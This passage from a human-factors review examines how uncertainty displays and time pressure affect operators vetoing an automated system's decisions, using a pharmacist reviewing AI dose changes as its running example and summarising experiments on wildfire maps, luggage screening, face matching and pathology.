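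The transparency maps used a single colour that grew fainter as the risk fell. In the first experiment, with 96 participants and nine narrow bands, people evacuated significantly less often with these maps than with any other kind when the risk was between 40% and 60%, even though they should have evacuated in all of those cases. Evacuating corresponds to vetoing here, so the faint colours lowered the catch rate.

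In a second experiment with 72 participants, Matzen and colleagues found that the transparency maps lowered evacuation in both blue and orange, so blue, an odd colour for fire, did not seem to be the cause. A third experiment, with 80 participants, added black borders to the bands. Evacuation rose slightly, though not significantly, and at risks of 30% to 50% it stayed below the rate for maps with a continuous colour gradient and contour lines.

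The cause remains unclear. People judge transparency inaccurately, the pale bands had little contrast with the background, and the researchers could not control the brightness of participants' screens. In an earlier wildfire study by Cheong and colleagues, participants chose to evacuate somewhat more often with transparency maps than with maps in several colours, so the effect may depend on the shades used.

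In these maps a fainter colour did mean a lower risk, but people exaggerated the difference. The mistake could be worse on a veto display that faded a dose change because the software lacked data. The pharmacist might dismiss that change as unimportant when she should check it.

### Forecasts that carry a second kind of doubt

A narrow forecast can still be based on poor evidence. The insulin forecast, for example, may come from a model trained on data from few patients like this one. Fygenson and colleagues tested ways to show both the spread of a forecast and the forecaster's confidence in it.

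The participants, members of the public in the United States, played an operator deciding whether to cut the power to an electrical circuit in an area with a high fire risk. Each chart showed the wind speed over the past hour and a forecast for the next hour, with the forecast's middle 50% shaded and a line at 50 miles an hour. The payments were set so that the best choice was to leave the power on when the chance of crossing the line was 25% or less, and to cut it when the chance was 50% or more.

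In the first experiment, 296 people saw some charts with a caption giving the forecaster's confidence as low or high, and others with no caption. Low-confidence captions made them more likely to cut the power at a 25% chance of crossing, but less likely to at 50% and 75%. High-confidence captions had little effect. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) had found this effect with simpler forecasts, and the experiment extends it to line charts.

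So a statement of low confidence weakens people's response to the risk on the chart instead of simply making them careful, and above the threshold this leads to missed vetoes. The participants couldn't look for more evidence, which would have been the sensible response. Low confidence in a forecast should prompt the pharmacist to open the patient's chart, and the screen could include an instruction to do so.

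The other two experiments replaced or supplemented the words with visual signs. In the second, 314 people saw either a caption alone or a caption with an icon that showed low, medium or high confidence through blur, transparency or a red, yellow and green scale. The third had 312 participants in four equal groups. One group saw only a caption, and the other three saw confidence shown on the forecast itself, through colour, transparency or a blurred grey "fog" around its edge. Most of these designs changed decisions about as much as words did.

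Transparent icons and fog were the exceptions. Below the threshold, these two designs made people more cautious than the other designs did when confidence was low. Above it, the difference between low and high confidence shrank. For the icons, this is the opposite of what would happen if people read faintness as low risk, perhaps because the instructions had explained what the icons meant. The fog was darkest when confidence was lowest. People rated it a worse sign of uncertainty than a blurred icon, but a better sign of danger.

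Labelling confidence as "medium" did not consistently have a different effect from labelling it "high", so a display could probably show a sign only when confidence is low.

### Reading colour as hazard

Fygenson and colleagues also asked how naturally each design represented uncertainty and danger. The red, yellow and green icons suggested danger much more naturally than any other icon, even though they were meant to show the forecaster's confidence. This didn't visibly distort people's choices, which were similar with colours and with words. But every chart in the experiment concerned the same danger, so people had little chance to confuse a doubtful forecast with a harmful outcome.

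Some dose changes can do much more harm than others. Suppose the infusion software marks a change red when its confidence is below 90% and green when it is above 95%. A fluid change with 85% confidence is marked red, and a morphine change with 97% confidence is marked green. The fluid change has a 15% chance of being wrong, below its veto threshold of 50%, so the pharmacist should let it through. The morphine change has a 3% chance of being wrong, above its threshold of about 0.5%, so she should stop it. If she took red to mean danger and green to mean safety, she would get both decisions wrong.

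The simplest remedy is to use colour to show hazard, since people will read it that way, and to base it on both the possible harm and the chance of error. The interface can then give reasons for uncertainty in words, such as "no kidney result since yesterday".

### A chart that works at a glance

A veto chart should mark the decision threshold so that the pharmacist doesn't have to remember it, but the threshold is different for each kind of change. On a ten-centimetre scale from 0 to 100%, the mark for the fluid change would be in the middle and the mark for the morphine change would be half a millimetre from the left edge.

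An interface can draw each risk as a multiple of its own threshold, so that the threshold mark is in the same place in every row. A 5% risk would then be a tenth of the threshold for the fluid change and about ten times the threshold for the morphine change, and the operator could scan down a list for bars that pass the mark. The bars can end at four times the threshold, because with the harms used here the operator should stop any change beyond that point without checking.

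The percentage should go at the end of the bar. Kay and colleagues tried placing the predicted arrival time along the right edge of the screen, but concluded that users could read the time and overlook the uncertainty. They moved the time onto the chart so that users would see both together.

Each visual property in a chart, such as length, position or colour, should show only one quantity. If a bar's length shows risk as a multiple of the threshold, its colour can show the same thing, but paleness shouldn't indicate missing data. An operator who saw a long, pale bar would have to work out whether the risk was serious or minor.

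Colours that show risk also need to differ in lightness, so that colour-blind operators can tell them apart. Eleven of the 626 people in Fygenson and colleagues' second and third experiments said they were colour-blind, and a large hospital staff will include several people who can't easily tell red from green. The researchers adjusted the lightness of their three colours so that they remained distinct in greyscale. A hospital can make a similar check by switching the veto screen to greyscale and asking a pharmacist which changes she would stop.

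## Numbers, words and charts tested against each other

A hospital choosing between "8% risk of error", "probably right" and a bar needs experiments that give comparable people the same information in different kinds of format. Matzen, Howell and colleagues noted in *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns* (2023) that few researchers have run such tests. Fewer still have studied the decisions people make. *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 86 papers on displays of uncertainty, in which work on how accurately people read a display outnumbered work on what they decided with it by about ten to one.

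### Weighing an aid's advice against one's own judgement

Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, asked people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. Participants judged the images either alone or with an automated aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave a colour and the strength of its evidence. In the first two experiments, it showed that strength as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. In the third, it used either words alone or words combined with a spatial display.

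The aid improved people's judgements, but they did about equally well with every format. They also fell well short of what they could have achieved by using the aid ideally.

That ideal comes from signal detection theory. The person and the aid each have some evidence about the image, and each has a sensitivity, d′. Suppose the person adds the two pieces of evidence together with weights a and b. The average gap between blue and orange images is then a·d′(person) + b·d′(aid), and the random noise in the sum has a standard deviation of √(a² + b²). The gap is largest relative to the noise when each weight is proportional to the matching d′, which gives

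$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{(d'_{\text{person}})^2 + (d'_{\text{aid}})^2}.$$

If a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the aid 93% of the time, and neither favours one colour, their d′ values are 1.68 and 2.95. Combining their judgements ideally would give a d′ of 3.40, or 95.5% right answers. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) describes seven strategies for combining the two judgements. Six of them would give this person the following results.

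| Strategy | d′ | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weight each source by its d′ (the ideal) | 3.40 | 95.5% |
| Give both sources equal weight | 3.28 | 94.9% |
| Start from the aid's colour and overrule it only on strong evidence | 3.09 | 93.9% |
| Always copy the better judge, here the aid | 2.95 | 93.0% |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid 93% of the time | 2.82 | 92.1% |
| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 2.21 | 86.5% |

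In three experiments with the same task and a 93% reliable aid, the 2017 paper found that people's sensitivity was closest to that of the two least efficient strategies, which are the last two rows with the numbers used here. People would probably have done better by copying the aid every time. They did no better when the aid reported the strength of its evidence than when it only named a colour, so they apparently made little use of the extra detail.

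A veto presents the same difficulty, because the pharmacist has to weigh the software's estimate against her own knowledge. In the example, the aid's evidence should get 64% of the weight and the person's own impression 36%, but none of the formats shows these weights. If people's mistakes come mainly from the weighting, a clearer cue will not help them much. Bartlett and McCarley also conclude that changing the format is unlikely to improve aided decisions dramatically.

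The ideal is probably too demanding for a hospital, though. The formula assumes that the person and the aid make mistakes independently, but the pharmacist and the software read much of the same chart, so an outdated patient weight could mislead both. The pharmacist may also find it easier to weigh a definite fact, such as a nurse's remark, than a vague impression of some dots.

The reliability of the aid matters more than the format of its cue. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley), aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved people's performance. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) explains that people came closer to the ideal with worse aids only because the best way to use a very poor aid is to ignore it. In one example, even ideal use of a 60% reliable aid would raise a person's performance from 80% to just 81%.

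### Leaving a house before a fire

In 2016, Cheong and other researchers ran three wildfire experiments in which a total of 180 people decided whether to stay in a house or leave it. Participants had no evidence beyond the display, which showed the risk of fire as text or on one of five kinds of map. Their pay depended on their decisions, and the tasks became harder from one experiment to the next.

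According to Cheong and colleagues' summary of this work, people decided about equally well with every format when they had enough time and no distractions. Under time pressure, they did best with maps that used a spectrum of different hues, and text was among the worst formats. The multi-hue maps beat maps that ran from light to dark, even though cartographers regard the light-to-dark maps as better designed. Matzen and colleagues also report that, under pressure, people did significantly worse with numerical information than with maps.

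Matzen and colleagues write that, with no time limit, people left more often and made the correct decision more often when they saw the risk in numbers, while Cheong's team emphasizes that the format made little difference to performance. Both could be true if the gain in correct decisions was small. A higher evacuation rate by itself shows only a change in response bias, so the result is weak evidence that text helps people tell dangerous fires from harmless ones when they have plenty of time.

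Later experiments also found that people were more cautious with text. The three experiments described earlier, which compared transparent maps with other kinds, included sentences that gave the chance of fire as a range, such as 40–50%. In all three, people evacuated more often with the sentences than with the maps. Matzen and colleagues attribute much of this gap to the transparent maps. With the other maps, people mostly evacuated about as often as with text.

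Some of the remaining gap arose because the maps contained more information than the sentences, so the comparison was not purely one of format. In one condition, the bands of risk were 30 percentage points wide. People who read "10–40%" could not tell whether the true risk was nearer 10% or 40%, and they seemed to go by the upper figure. People with a map could see that the cabin was near the safer edge of its band, and they were less likely to leave.

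The shading of the map matters too. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) repeated the task with maps whose colours varied in darkness. Across three experiments, people evacuated in 65% to 67% of cases with text and in 57% to 64% with maps. Evacuating was the best choice in two thirds of the risk bands, so people with text evacuated about as often as they should have, although an overall rate can't show whether they did so in the right cases. When the coloured bands were on a dark background, the difference between text and maps was no longer significant. Results for one set of maps may therefore hold only for maps with particular colours.

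When people saw a single risk value instead of a map, pictures made them more cautious than numbers did, and they evacuated more often. In the 2023 paper, Matzen and colleagues compared statements such as "a 60 in 100 chance" with icon arrays, which are grids of small pictures. The result held in both experiments, which had 50 and 48 participants, and most decisions took about two seconds. In the first experiment, the format affected decisions at intermediate risks but hardly mattered at very high or very low ones.

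The payments show whether this caution was useful. Leaving a house that survived earned 7 cents less than staying, and staying in a house that burned earned 13 cents less than leaving. By the threshold formula, people should have left when the risk was above 7/(7 + 13), or 35%. When an ordered array of 100 icons showed a risk of 38–39%, they left only 25% of the time. At 41–42%, where the coloured icons had begun to fill another row, they left 42% of the time. When the same number of icons appeared in random order, they left 60% of the time. The extra caution helped because they should have left in all of these cases. At risks below 35%, it would have cost them money.

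Only 4 of the 98 participants made consistent decisions whatever the format. One of them followed the most profitable rule, and the other three left whenever the risk was at least 50%.

In 2005, Bisantz and colleagues had people buy shares using words, numbers or pictures that showed the probability that each stock would do well. According to Matzen and colleagues, people with visual displays bought more cautiously, spreading their money over more small purchases. As the range of probabilities narrowed, these people behaved more like those who had numbers. This suggests that some of the caution came from the vagueness of the picture, but that can't be the whole explanation because the icon arrays showed exact values and still made people more cautious.

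### Reading a probability from a word or a line

Dhami and colleagues gave three charts to each of the Dutch analysts and cadets who put percentages on official probability words. The charts had 12 suspects around a central point, with a line joining each suspect to the centre. Participants used the lines to estimate the percentage chance that each suspect belonged to an insurgent group. One chart had a probability word on each line, another used lines from white to black, and the third used lines of different thickness. The charts had no key, and participants had no time limit.

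The researchers measured how far people's estimates rose when the intended probability rose. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.8 means the estimate rises 8 points for every 10-point rise in the intended probability. The average was 0.80 for words, 0.77 for darkness and 0.72 for thickness. Words scored significantly higher than thickness, but the other differences were not significant. When an item came up twice, people gave the same estimate 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Again, only the difference between words and thickness was significant.

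About 19% of participants took darker lines to mean a lower probability, and 7% took thicker lines to mean the same. The researchers had given no instructions about direction, so they counted either reading as valid, which favored the lines. On a veto screen, an operator who read the scale backwards would stop the safest changes and let the most dangerous ones through. A key would prevent most of these mistakes and might also improve the estimates, so the lines could do better in practice than they did here.

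None of the three formats produced much agreement between people. The gap between the highest and lowest estimates for the same item averaged 64 percentage points for words, 56 for darkness and 53 for thickness, with no significant difference between the formats. These gaps are far too wide to separate the changes the pharmacist should let through from those she should check or stop. Dhami and colleagues left numbers out of the experiment because they were looking for an alternative that intelligence agencies might accept.

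### Trusting a chatbot's answer

The largest comparison, the chatbot experiment by Warren and colleagues described earlier, measured opinions instead of decisions or estimates. Each person saw a right or wrong answer about gardening, physics or medicine, with an indicator of confidence, links to sources or nothing extra. Some people saw a label for high or low confidence, others a more prominent label in a speech bubble, and others a figure of 85% or 30%. Another group saw sources together with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Everyone had to look at the screen for at least thirty seconds, which is the full length of the pharmacist's veto window.

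People trusted the chatbot most when they saw a plain label and least when they saw a percentage. The difference was statistically significant but small, about an eighth of a standard deviation. Once people learned whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the answer's correctness changed trust by almost two standard deviations. Most of the eight people interviewed earlier had preferred percentages to labels, so their preferences would not have predicted which format users trusted most.

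The results don't clearly show that the plain label worked best. High and low confidence each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so neither was a useful guide to whether an answer was correct. The labels and percentages may also have meant different things to readers. Someone who read "low confidence" might have imagined a 60% chance that the answer was right, when the corresponding percentage was only 30%. The group that saw a sentence expressing confidence also saw links to sources, so its results can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the links.

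### Why the results conflict

In the fire experiments, people had only the display to go on, and small changes in its appearance changed their choices. In the dot experiments, people also had the image itself, and their performance depended heavily on how they combined the two. A veto can involve either kind of task. When the pharmacist lets a change through at a glance, she relies almost entirely on the screen, so its format could easily affect her decision. Once she opens the patient's chart, the format probably matters less than the weight she gives to what she finds there. It therefore makes sense to design the display mainly for that first glance.

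A dose change has a single risk and no location, so the experiments with icon arrays are a better guide for the hospital than those with maps. They suggest that the pharmacist would veto more changes when shown a picture of the risk than when shown a number. This could help an operator who approves too many wrong changes, but an operator who already vetoes too many right ones would do more harm.

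Which format performs best can also depend on the outcome measured. *Understanding the challenges in bushfire map use and effective decision-making* cites a 2016 study by Cao and colleagues as evidence that maps can help people understand a bushfire better than text messages do. Text could still lead more people to evacuate, because someone who understands exactly where a fire is may reasonably decide to stay. More trust is also not always an improvement, because if a label raises people's trust in right and wrong answers equally, they will reject fewer of both.

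Overall accuracy can hide differences in how often operators recover from an AI's mistakes, which matters for a veto. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solving visual puzzles were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time across four kinds of AI support, and the differences were not significant. But they recovered from 37.5% of the AI's mistakes when they saw its predicted probabilities, and from only 16.2% when they read its explanations. They also agreed with fewer of its correct answers when they saw probabilities (75.8%, against 84.2% with explanations). Probabilities and explanations contain different information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format, and the paper reports the recovery rates without a significance test.

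Among the experiments below, only the 2016 fire studies compared formats both with and without time pressure.

| Study | Formats | Time limit | Outcome | Best format, if any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and McCarley, dot images | Raw value, likelihood ratio, confidence rating; words with or without a spatial display | Not varied | Sensitivity with the aid | None |
| Cheong's 2016 fire experiments, without time pressure | Text, five kinds of map | No | Decisions to stay or leave | Little difference |
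| Cheong's 2016 fire experiments, under time pressure | Text, five kinds of map | Yes | Decisions to stay or leave | Maps with a spectrum of hues; text among the worst |
| Matzen and colleagues, transparent and other maps | Text, several kinds of map | No | Evacuation rate | More evacuation with text, mainly compared with transparent maps |
| Matzen, light and dark maps | Text, maps of varying darkness | No | Evacuation rate | More evacuation with text, but no significant difference on a dark background |
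| Matzen and colleagues, icon arrays | Frequencies in numbers, icon arrays | No | Evacuation rate | More evacuation with icons |
| Dhami and colleagues | Words, darkness of lines, thickness of lines | No | Probability estimates | Words better than thickness, no clear difference from darkness |
| Warren and colleagues | Labels, speech bubbles, percentages, sentences with sources | At least 30 seconds, no upper limit | Trust | Labels slightly ahead of percentages until people learned whether the answer was right |

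## What time pressure does to the operator's reading and choice

A pharmacist with thirty seconds can read the announced dose and perhaps a few items in the patient's chart. Reading less makes her judgement worse, and time pressure also changes which items she reads and what she does when she is unsure.

### How haste changes a judgement

Suppose the items in the chart are equally informative and independent of each other. Sensitivity then grows with the square root of the number she reads, n:

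$$d'_n = \sqrt{n}\; d'_1$$

The earlier formula for combining a person with an aid also applies to combining several pieces of evidence. If the pharmacist's d′ of 2.12 comes from four items, each item alone gives her a d′ of 1.06, and reading only two gives her 1.50. If her general readiness to veto stays the same, her catch rate falls from 80% to 70% and her false veto rate rises from 10% to 17%.

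She may also not pick the two most useful items. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research on how time affects people who work with autonomous systems. Under time pressure, people's attention narrows to the most salient cues, and they may decide on less evidence. On a veto screen, the most salient cue could be a red bar or a large percentage, even if a line of small print matters more for this patient. Experts cope better because they have learned which few cues to trust.

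Haste can also make people respond less to uncertainty. *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (Wu, Schulz and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 99 people chose repeatedly among four options with unknown payoffs, either at their own pace or within 0.4 seconds. At their own pace, people slowed down when the options were uncertain. Under the time limit, uncertainty influenced them less, and they were more likely to repeat their previous choice. A veto window is much longer than 0.4 seconds, and these people learned about the uncertainty from experience rather than from a display. But the result gives some reason to doubt that a hurried operator will use a separate warning about missing data.

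Lastly, time pressure shifts operators towards the system's answer. People tend to start from the first information they see, called an anchor, and adjust their opinion from there. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an AI's recommendation works as an anchor, and that people with little time stop adjusting too early.

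For the pharmacist, this would mean a higher c. If her c rises from 0.22 to 0.60 and her d′ has fallen to 1.50, she catches 56% of wrong changes and vetoes 9% of right ones. Her false veto rate is then slightly lower than it was without time pressure. A hospital that counted only complaints about blocked doses would think she had improved, although she misses 44% of wrong changes instead of 20%.

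### Viewing time, deadlines and queues

Researchers create time pressure in several ways. Some remove the evidence after a few seconds but let people answer whenever they like, so people have to decide from memory. Others leave the evidence on the screen and set a deadline for the answer, as a veto window does. People can then choose how to divide the time between reading and thinking.

A third method is to give people many cases and one overall time limit, so that time spent on one case leaves less for the others. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people classified distorted images under such a limit. For each image, they could accept the AI's label, which was shown with the AI's confidence, or work out the answer themselves.

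On a busy ward, the pharmacist may have several changes to review at once. If five appear together, each with a thirty-second deadline, she has an average of six seconds for each. An experiment that presents one case at a time with a thirty-second deadline would not show how she copes with a queue.

### Accepting or rejecting advice by a deadline

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) studied the task closest to a veto. Participants managed a group of uninhabited vehicles and had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated aid's choice of vehicle for each mission. With the shorter limit, they used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report that participants detected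 fewer of the aid's mistakes under the shorter limit.

Tatasciore and Loft also varied transparency, or how much the display showed about what information the aid used and how it reached its recommendation. More transparency improved accuracy overall but did not reduce the harm from the shorter time limit. A hospital could therefore have good reason to add these details to its veto screen, but it should not expect them to make up for a time limit that is too short.

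*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports an experiment that shows more of what people do differently when they hurry. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, with a limit of 5 or 10 seconds per bag. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, they could see only a small part at a time, through a frame they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could track their search. For half of the bags, a simulated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a threat.

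Sensitivity was 30% lower for people with 5 seconds (1.96) than for people with 10 seconds (2.81). The square-root formula predicts almost exactly this drop when the evidence is halved. The match may be a coincidence, because people with less time also searched faster, uncovering 14.7% of the image per second instead of 11.3%. When a bag contained no threat, they still stopped searching after seeing less of it.

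The shorter limit also made people more willing to clear a bag. Their miss rate rose by 9.4 percentage points, but their false alarm rate rose by only 4. Some of the extra misses may have come from people who were still searching when time ran out, because the rules then counted the bag as clear. Doing nothing has the same effect in a veto, where the decision goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

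Rieger and colleagues placed 70% of the threats in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 points more accurate when the threat was there than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, the location made no difference. A pharmacist who has learned that most mistakes involve an old kidney result would probably check the kidney result first and, with little time, could miss an incorrectly recorded weight.

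The earlier example's figures for a hasty check were pessimistic compared with the results of this experiment. In the example, haste cut the pharmacist's d′ by 60%, from 2.12 to 0.84, so a hasty check was the best choice only for risks between about 3.1% and 6.8%. If haste cuts d′ by only 30%, as it did in the experiment, and her response bias and the cost of checking stay the same, a hasty check is the best choice for risks between about 2% and 11%.

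### When the aid makes up for lost time

The luggage experiment found no evidence that people relied more on the aid when they were in a hurry. They had little reason to, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. Results differ when the aid is better than the person.

In Rieger and Manzey (2022), *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, people searched a simulated medical image for target letters. In both experiments, time pressure lowered their sensitivity when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image under time pressure and when they had the aid, which suggests that they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. People using the aid were always less sensitive than the aid alone.

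That is a good reason to use the aid for someone who only wants the right answer. It is less reassuring when the operator's job is to veto bad decisions, because an operator who simply agrees with the aid will not catch its mistakes.

Other luggage studies give mixed evidence on how general this protection is. Salatino and colleagues describe a study with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. Time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites luggage research in which time pressure harmed only people without an aid.

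Looking something up also helps less when time is short. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), participants answered clinical questions unaided and without a time limit, then tried again with a search system for medical literature. The share of right answers rose by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but only 10 points under high time pressure. Participants had the same search system in both cases, but they needed time to find and read the relevant passage. The pharmacist faces a similar problem when she opens a chart.

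### Two seconds to look at a face

Hua and colleagues limited viewing time but not response time. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both photographs showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The system was right for 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and participants knew this figure.

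Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after people saw the system's answer. The first column of results below is calculated from the averages in the paper.

| Viewing time | Right before seeing the system's answer | Right afterwards | Pairs on which people changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

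The system helped most when people had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. They also changed their answers more often than after 10 seconds, but not necessarily because they trusted the system more. Their first answers were worse, so the system's answers differed from theirs more often. At every viewing time, they would have done much better by copying the system's answers.

On pairs that the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its answer, by a relative 44% with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues had predicted that time pressure would make people accept more of the system's errors, but the fall did not differ significantly between viewing times.

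That result is inconclusive. Each person saw only two system errors at each viewing time, so their score on these pairs could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and the study could easily have missed a real increase in accepted errors. The percentages differ in the predicted direction but are also compatible with no effect. Showing each person twenty errors at each viewing time, with the system still right 92.3% of the time, would take 260 pairs of faces per viewing time. Hua and colleagues' first attempt, which used a different and easier face test, also produced the predicted pattern without significant effects.

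Across all viewing times, people ended up rejecting about a quarter of the system's wrong answers and a sixth of its right ones. The paper's figures therefore give a d′ of only about 0.3, as a rough estimate of how well people oversaw the system. One reason may be that the errors involved difficult faces, since the researchers had chosen pairs that were hard for a real recognition algorithm to classify.

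### Which answer comes first

Swaroop and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see the AI's advice before or after forming their own opinion. In their second experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles, using a set of rules to choose medicines for sick aliens. About half worked against two timers, one for the whole session and one with a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. They could exceed the recommended limit, so the task was closer to working through a queue than to acting within a veto window.

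The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. "Poor advice" below means a second-best or wrong recommendation. People scored one point for the best medicine and half a point for the second-best. Each cell lists the result without timers first.

| | Followed poor advice | Average score | Seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice before own answer | 41%; 59% | 0.77; 0.74 | 76; 41 |
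| Advice after own answer | 36%; 44% | 0.79; 0.76 | 79; 55 |
| No AI | – | 0.66; 0.51 | 86; 44 |

The timers lowered the catch rate from 59% to 41% when the advice came first, and from 64% to 56% when people had to answer before seeing the advice. The average score hardly changed in either group.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants judged spatial puzzles or estimated counts, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Those with more time to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of shortening the time before the suggestion appeared depended on the task.

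Both results make sense if people who run short of time keep the answer they already have, which was their own in Cao and colleagues' experiment and the AI's when Swaroop and colleagues showed the advice first. On a veto screen, a shortage of time pushes the operator towards letting the system's action through, both because she sees it first and because it goes ahead if she does nothing.

The order of the answers may also explain why researchers summarize this field differently. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much programmers rely on AI, says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls the findings mixed.

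People can keep rushing after time pressure ends. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. After a shift with timers, they kept working quickly in the next shift without them. If pharmacists do the same, a hospital that lengthens the veto window at night may not get more careful checks from staff used to the daytime pace.

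### Results from trained operators

Most of these experiments used students, online volunteers or other novices, but Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 people who worked in pathology, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had 10 seconds per image, shown by a countdown.

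The researchers measured how far each person had moved towards the AI's estimate with

$$r = \frac{|F-I|}{|F-I| + |F-A|},$$

where I is the person's estimate alone, A is the AI's and F is the final one. If a pathologist said 20% alone, the AI says 40% and the pathologist now says 35%, r is 15/(15 + 5), or 0.75. The average r was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but significant rise. Some of it may be noise, because hurried estimates vary more and the formula counts any change from the first estimate, even one in the wrong direction.

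Rosbach and colleagues also counted the cases where someone had been right alone but then followed the AI to a wrong estimate. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a cut-off that matters for genetic testing. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. The errors made under the countdown were larger, averaging 28 points from the true value compared with 19, but with so few cases, that difference could be chance. A veto is a yes-or-no decision, so the number of errors matters more here than their size. The study found no increase in that number under time pressure, but it was too small to rule one out.

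More experienced staff relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a pathology laboratory usually comes from the number of cases rather than a countdown, so their results may not apply to a normal working day.

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Playing drone operators, the participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. In half of the conditions, an AI gave a recommendation after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers found no effect of the time limit on how often participants attacked. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants felt slightly less responsible with the short limit (71, against 73 with the long one) and with the AI (69, against 75 without it). The analysis counted attacks, so it does not show whether the short limit made people follow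 more of the AI's bad advice.

Time pressure lowers accuracy even among trained people. In *The PERFORM Study* (2025), medical residents working without an aid answered 73.2% of obstetrics and gynaecology questions correctly when they had no time limit and 49.6% when they had one. The timed questions were somewhat harder, and adjusting for this raises the second figure to 56.5%.

Professionals may also speed up when nobody sets a deadline, so a long veto window doesn't guarantee that operators will use the time. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists averaged 21 seconds per examination without AI and 13 seconds with it. With the AI, the share of cancers they flagged fell by 7%, while the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared rose by 28%.

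### Reading uncertainty against the clock

None of these experiments with AI advice or automated aids compared numbers, words and charts under different time limits. Tatasciore and Loft varied the amount of explanation, and Swaroop and colleagues varied when the advice appeared. The main evidence on formats is still the 2016 wildfire experiments, in which maps with several hues worked better than text under time pressure.

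*Effects of Uncertainty Visualization on Map-Based Decision Making Under Time Pressure* (Korporaal and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2011 experiment by Wilkening and Fabrikant in which participants had to find ground level enough for a helicopter to land. They did better with coloured slope classes than with three kinds of contour map, with or without shading. They did best under medium time pressure and worst under high pressure, so a moderate deadline may help people concentrate. The maps showed slope but not how uncertain it was.

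In their own experiment, Korporaal and colleagues added uncertainty to such a map. They asked 34 people with no special training to choose the best of six landing sites for a mountain rescue. On half the maps, dots marked areas where the slope might be steeper or gentler than its colour indicated. Half the participants had 25 seconds to choose, and the others had no time limit. The researchers set the limit one standard deviation below the average time taken by 11 other people, which was 34.8 seconds. If decision times follow a normal curve, about 84% of unhurried decisions would take longer than 25 seconds.

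Neither the dots nor the deadline significantly changed accuracy, which averaged 89%. But the dots changed which of the acceptable sites people chose. With the dots, the odds of choosing a level site further from the injured person over a closer but steeper one were almost four times as high, and the deadline did not significantly alter this effect. People without a deadline spent longer on the maps with dots but were no more accurate.

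People with a deadline still noticed the sign of uncertainty and acted on it, unlike the people in Wu and colleagues' experiment, who had less than half a second. However, the participants with a deadline reported no more stress than the others, and the task may have been too easy for haste to do much harm. A veto display with equally simple marks might still work in a thirty-second window, but this experiment provides little evidence about an operator who has several windows open at once.

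Korporaal and colleagues also left unanswered decisions out of their accuracy figures. Participants with the 25-second limit ran out of time in 28 of their 272 decisions, about 10%. In a veto system, the AI's decision would have gone ahead in all 28 cases. If the pharmacist ran out of time equally often, her catch rate would fall from 80% to about 72%, even if haste did not affect the decisions she completed.

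## Whether confidence or reasons help operators catch errors

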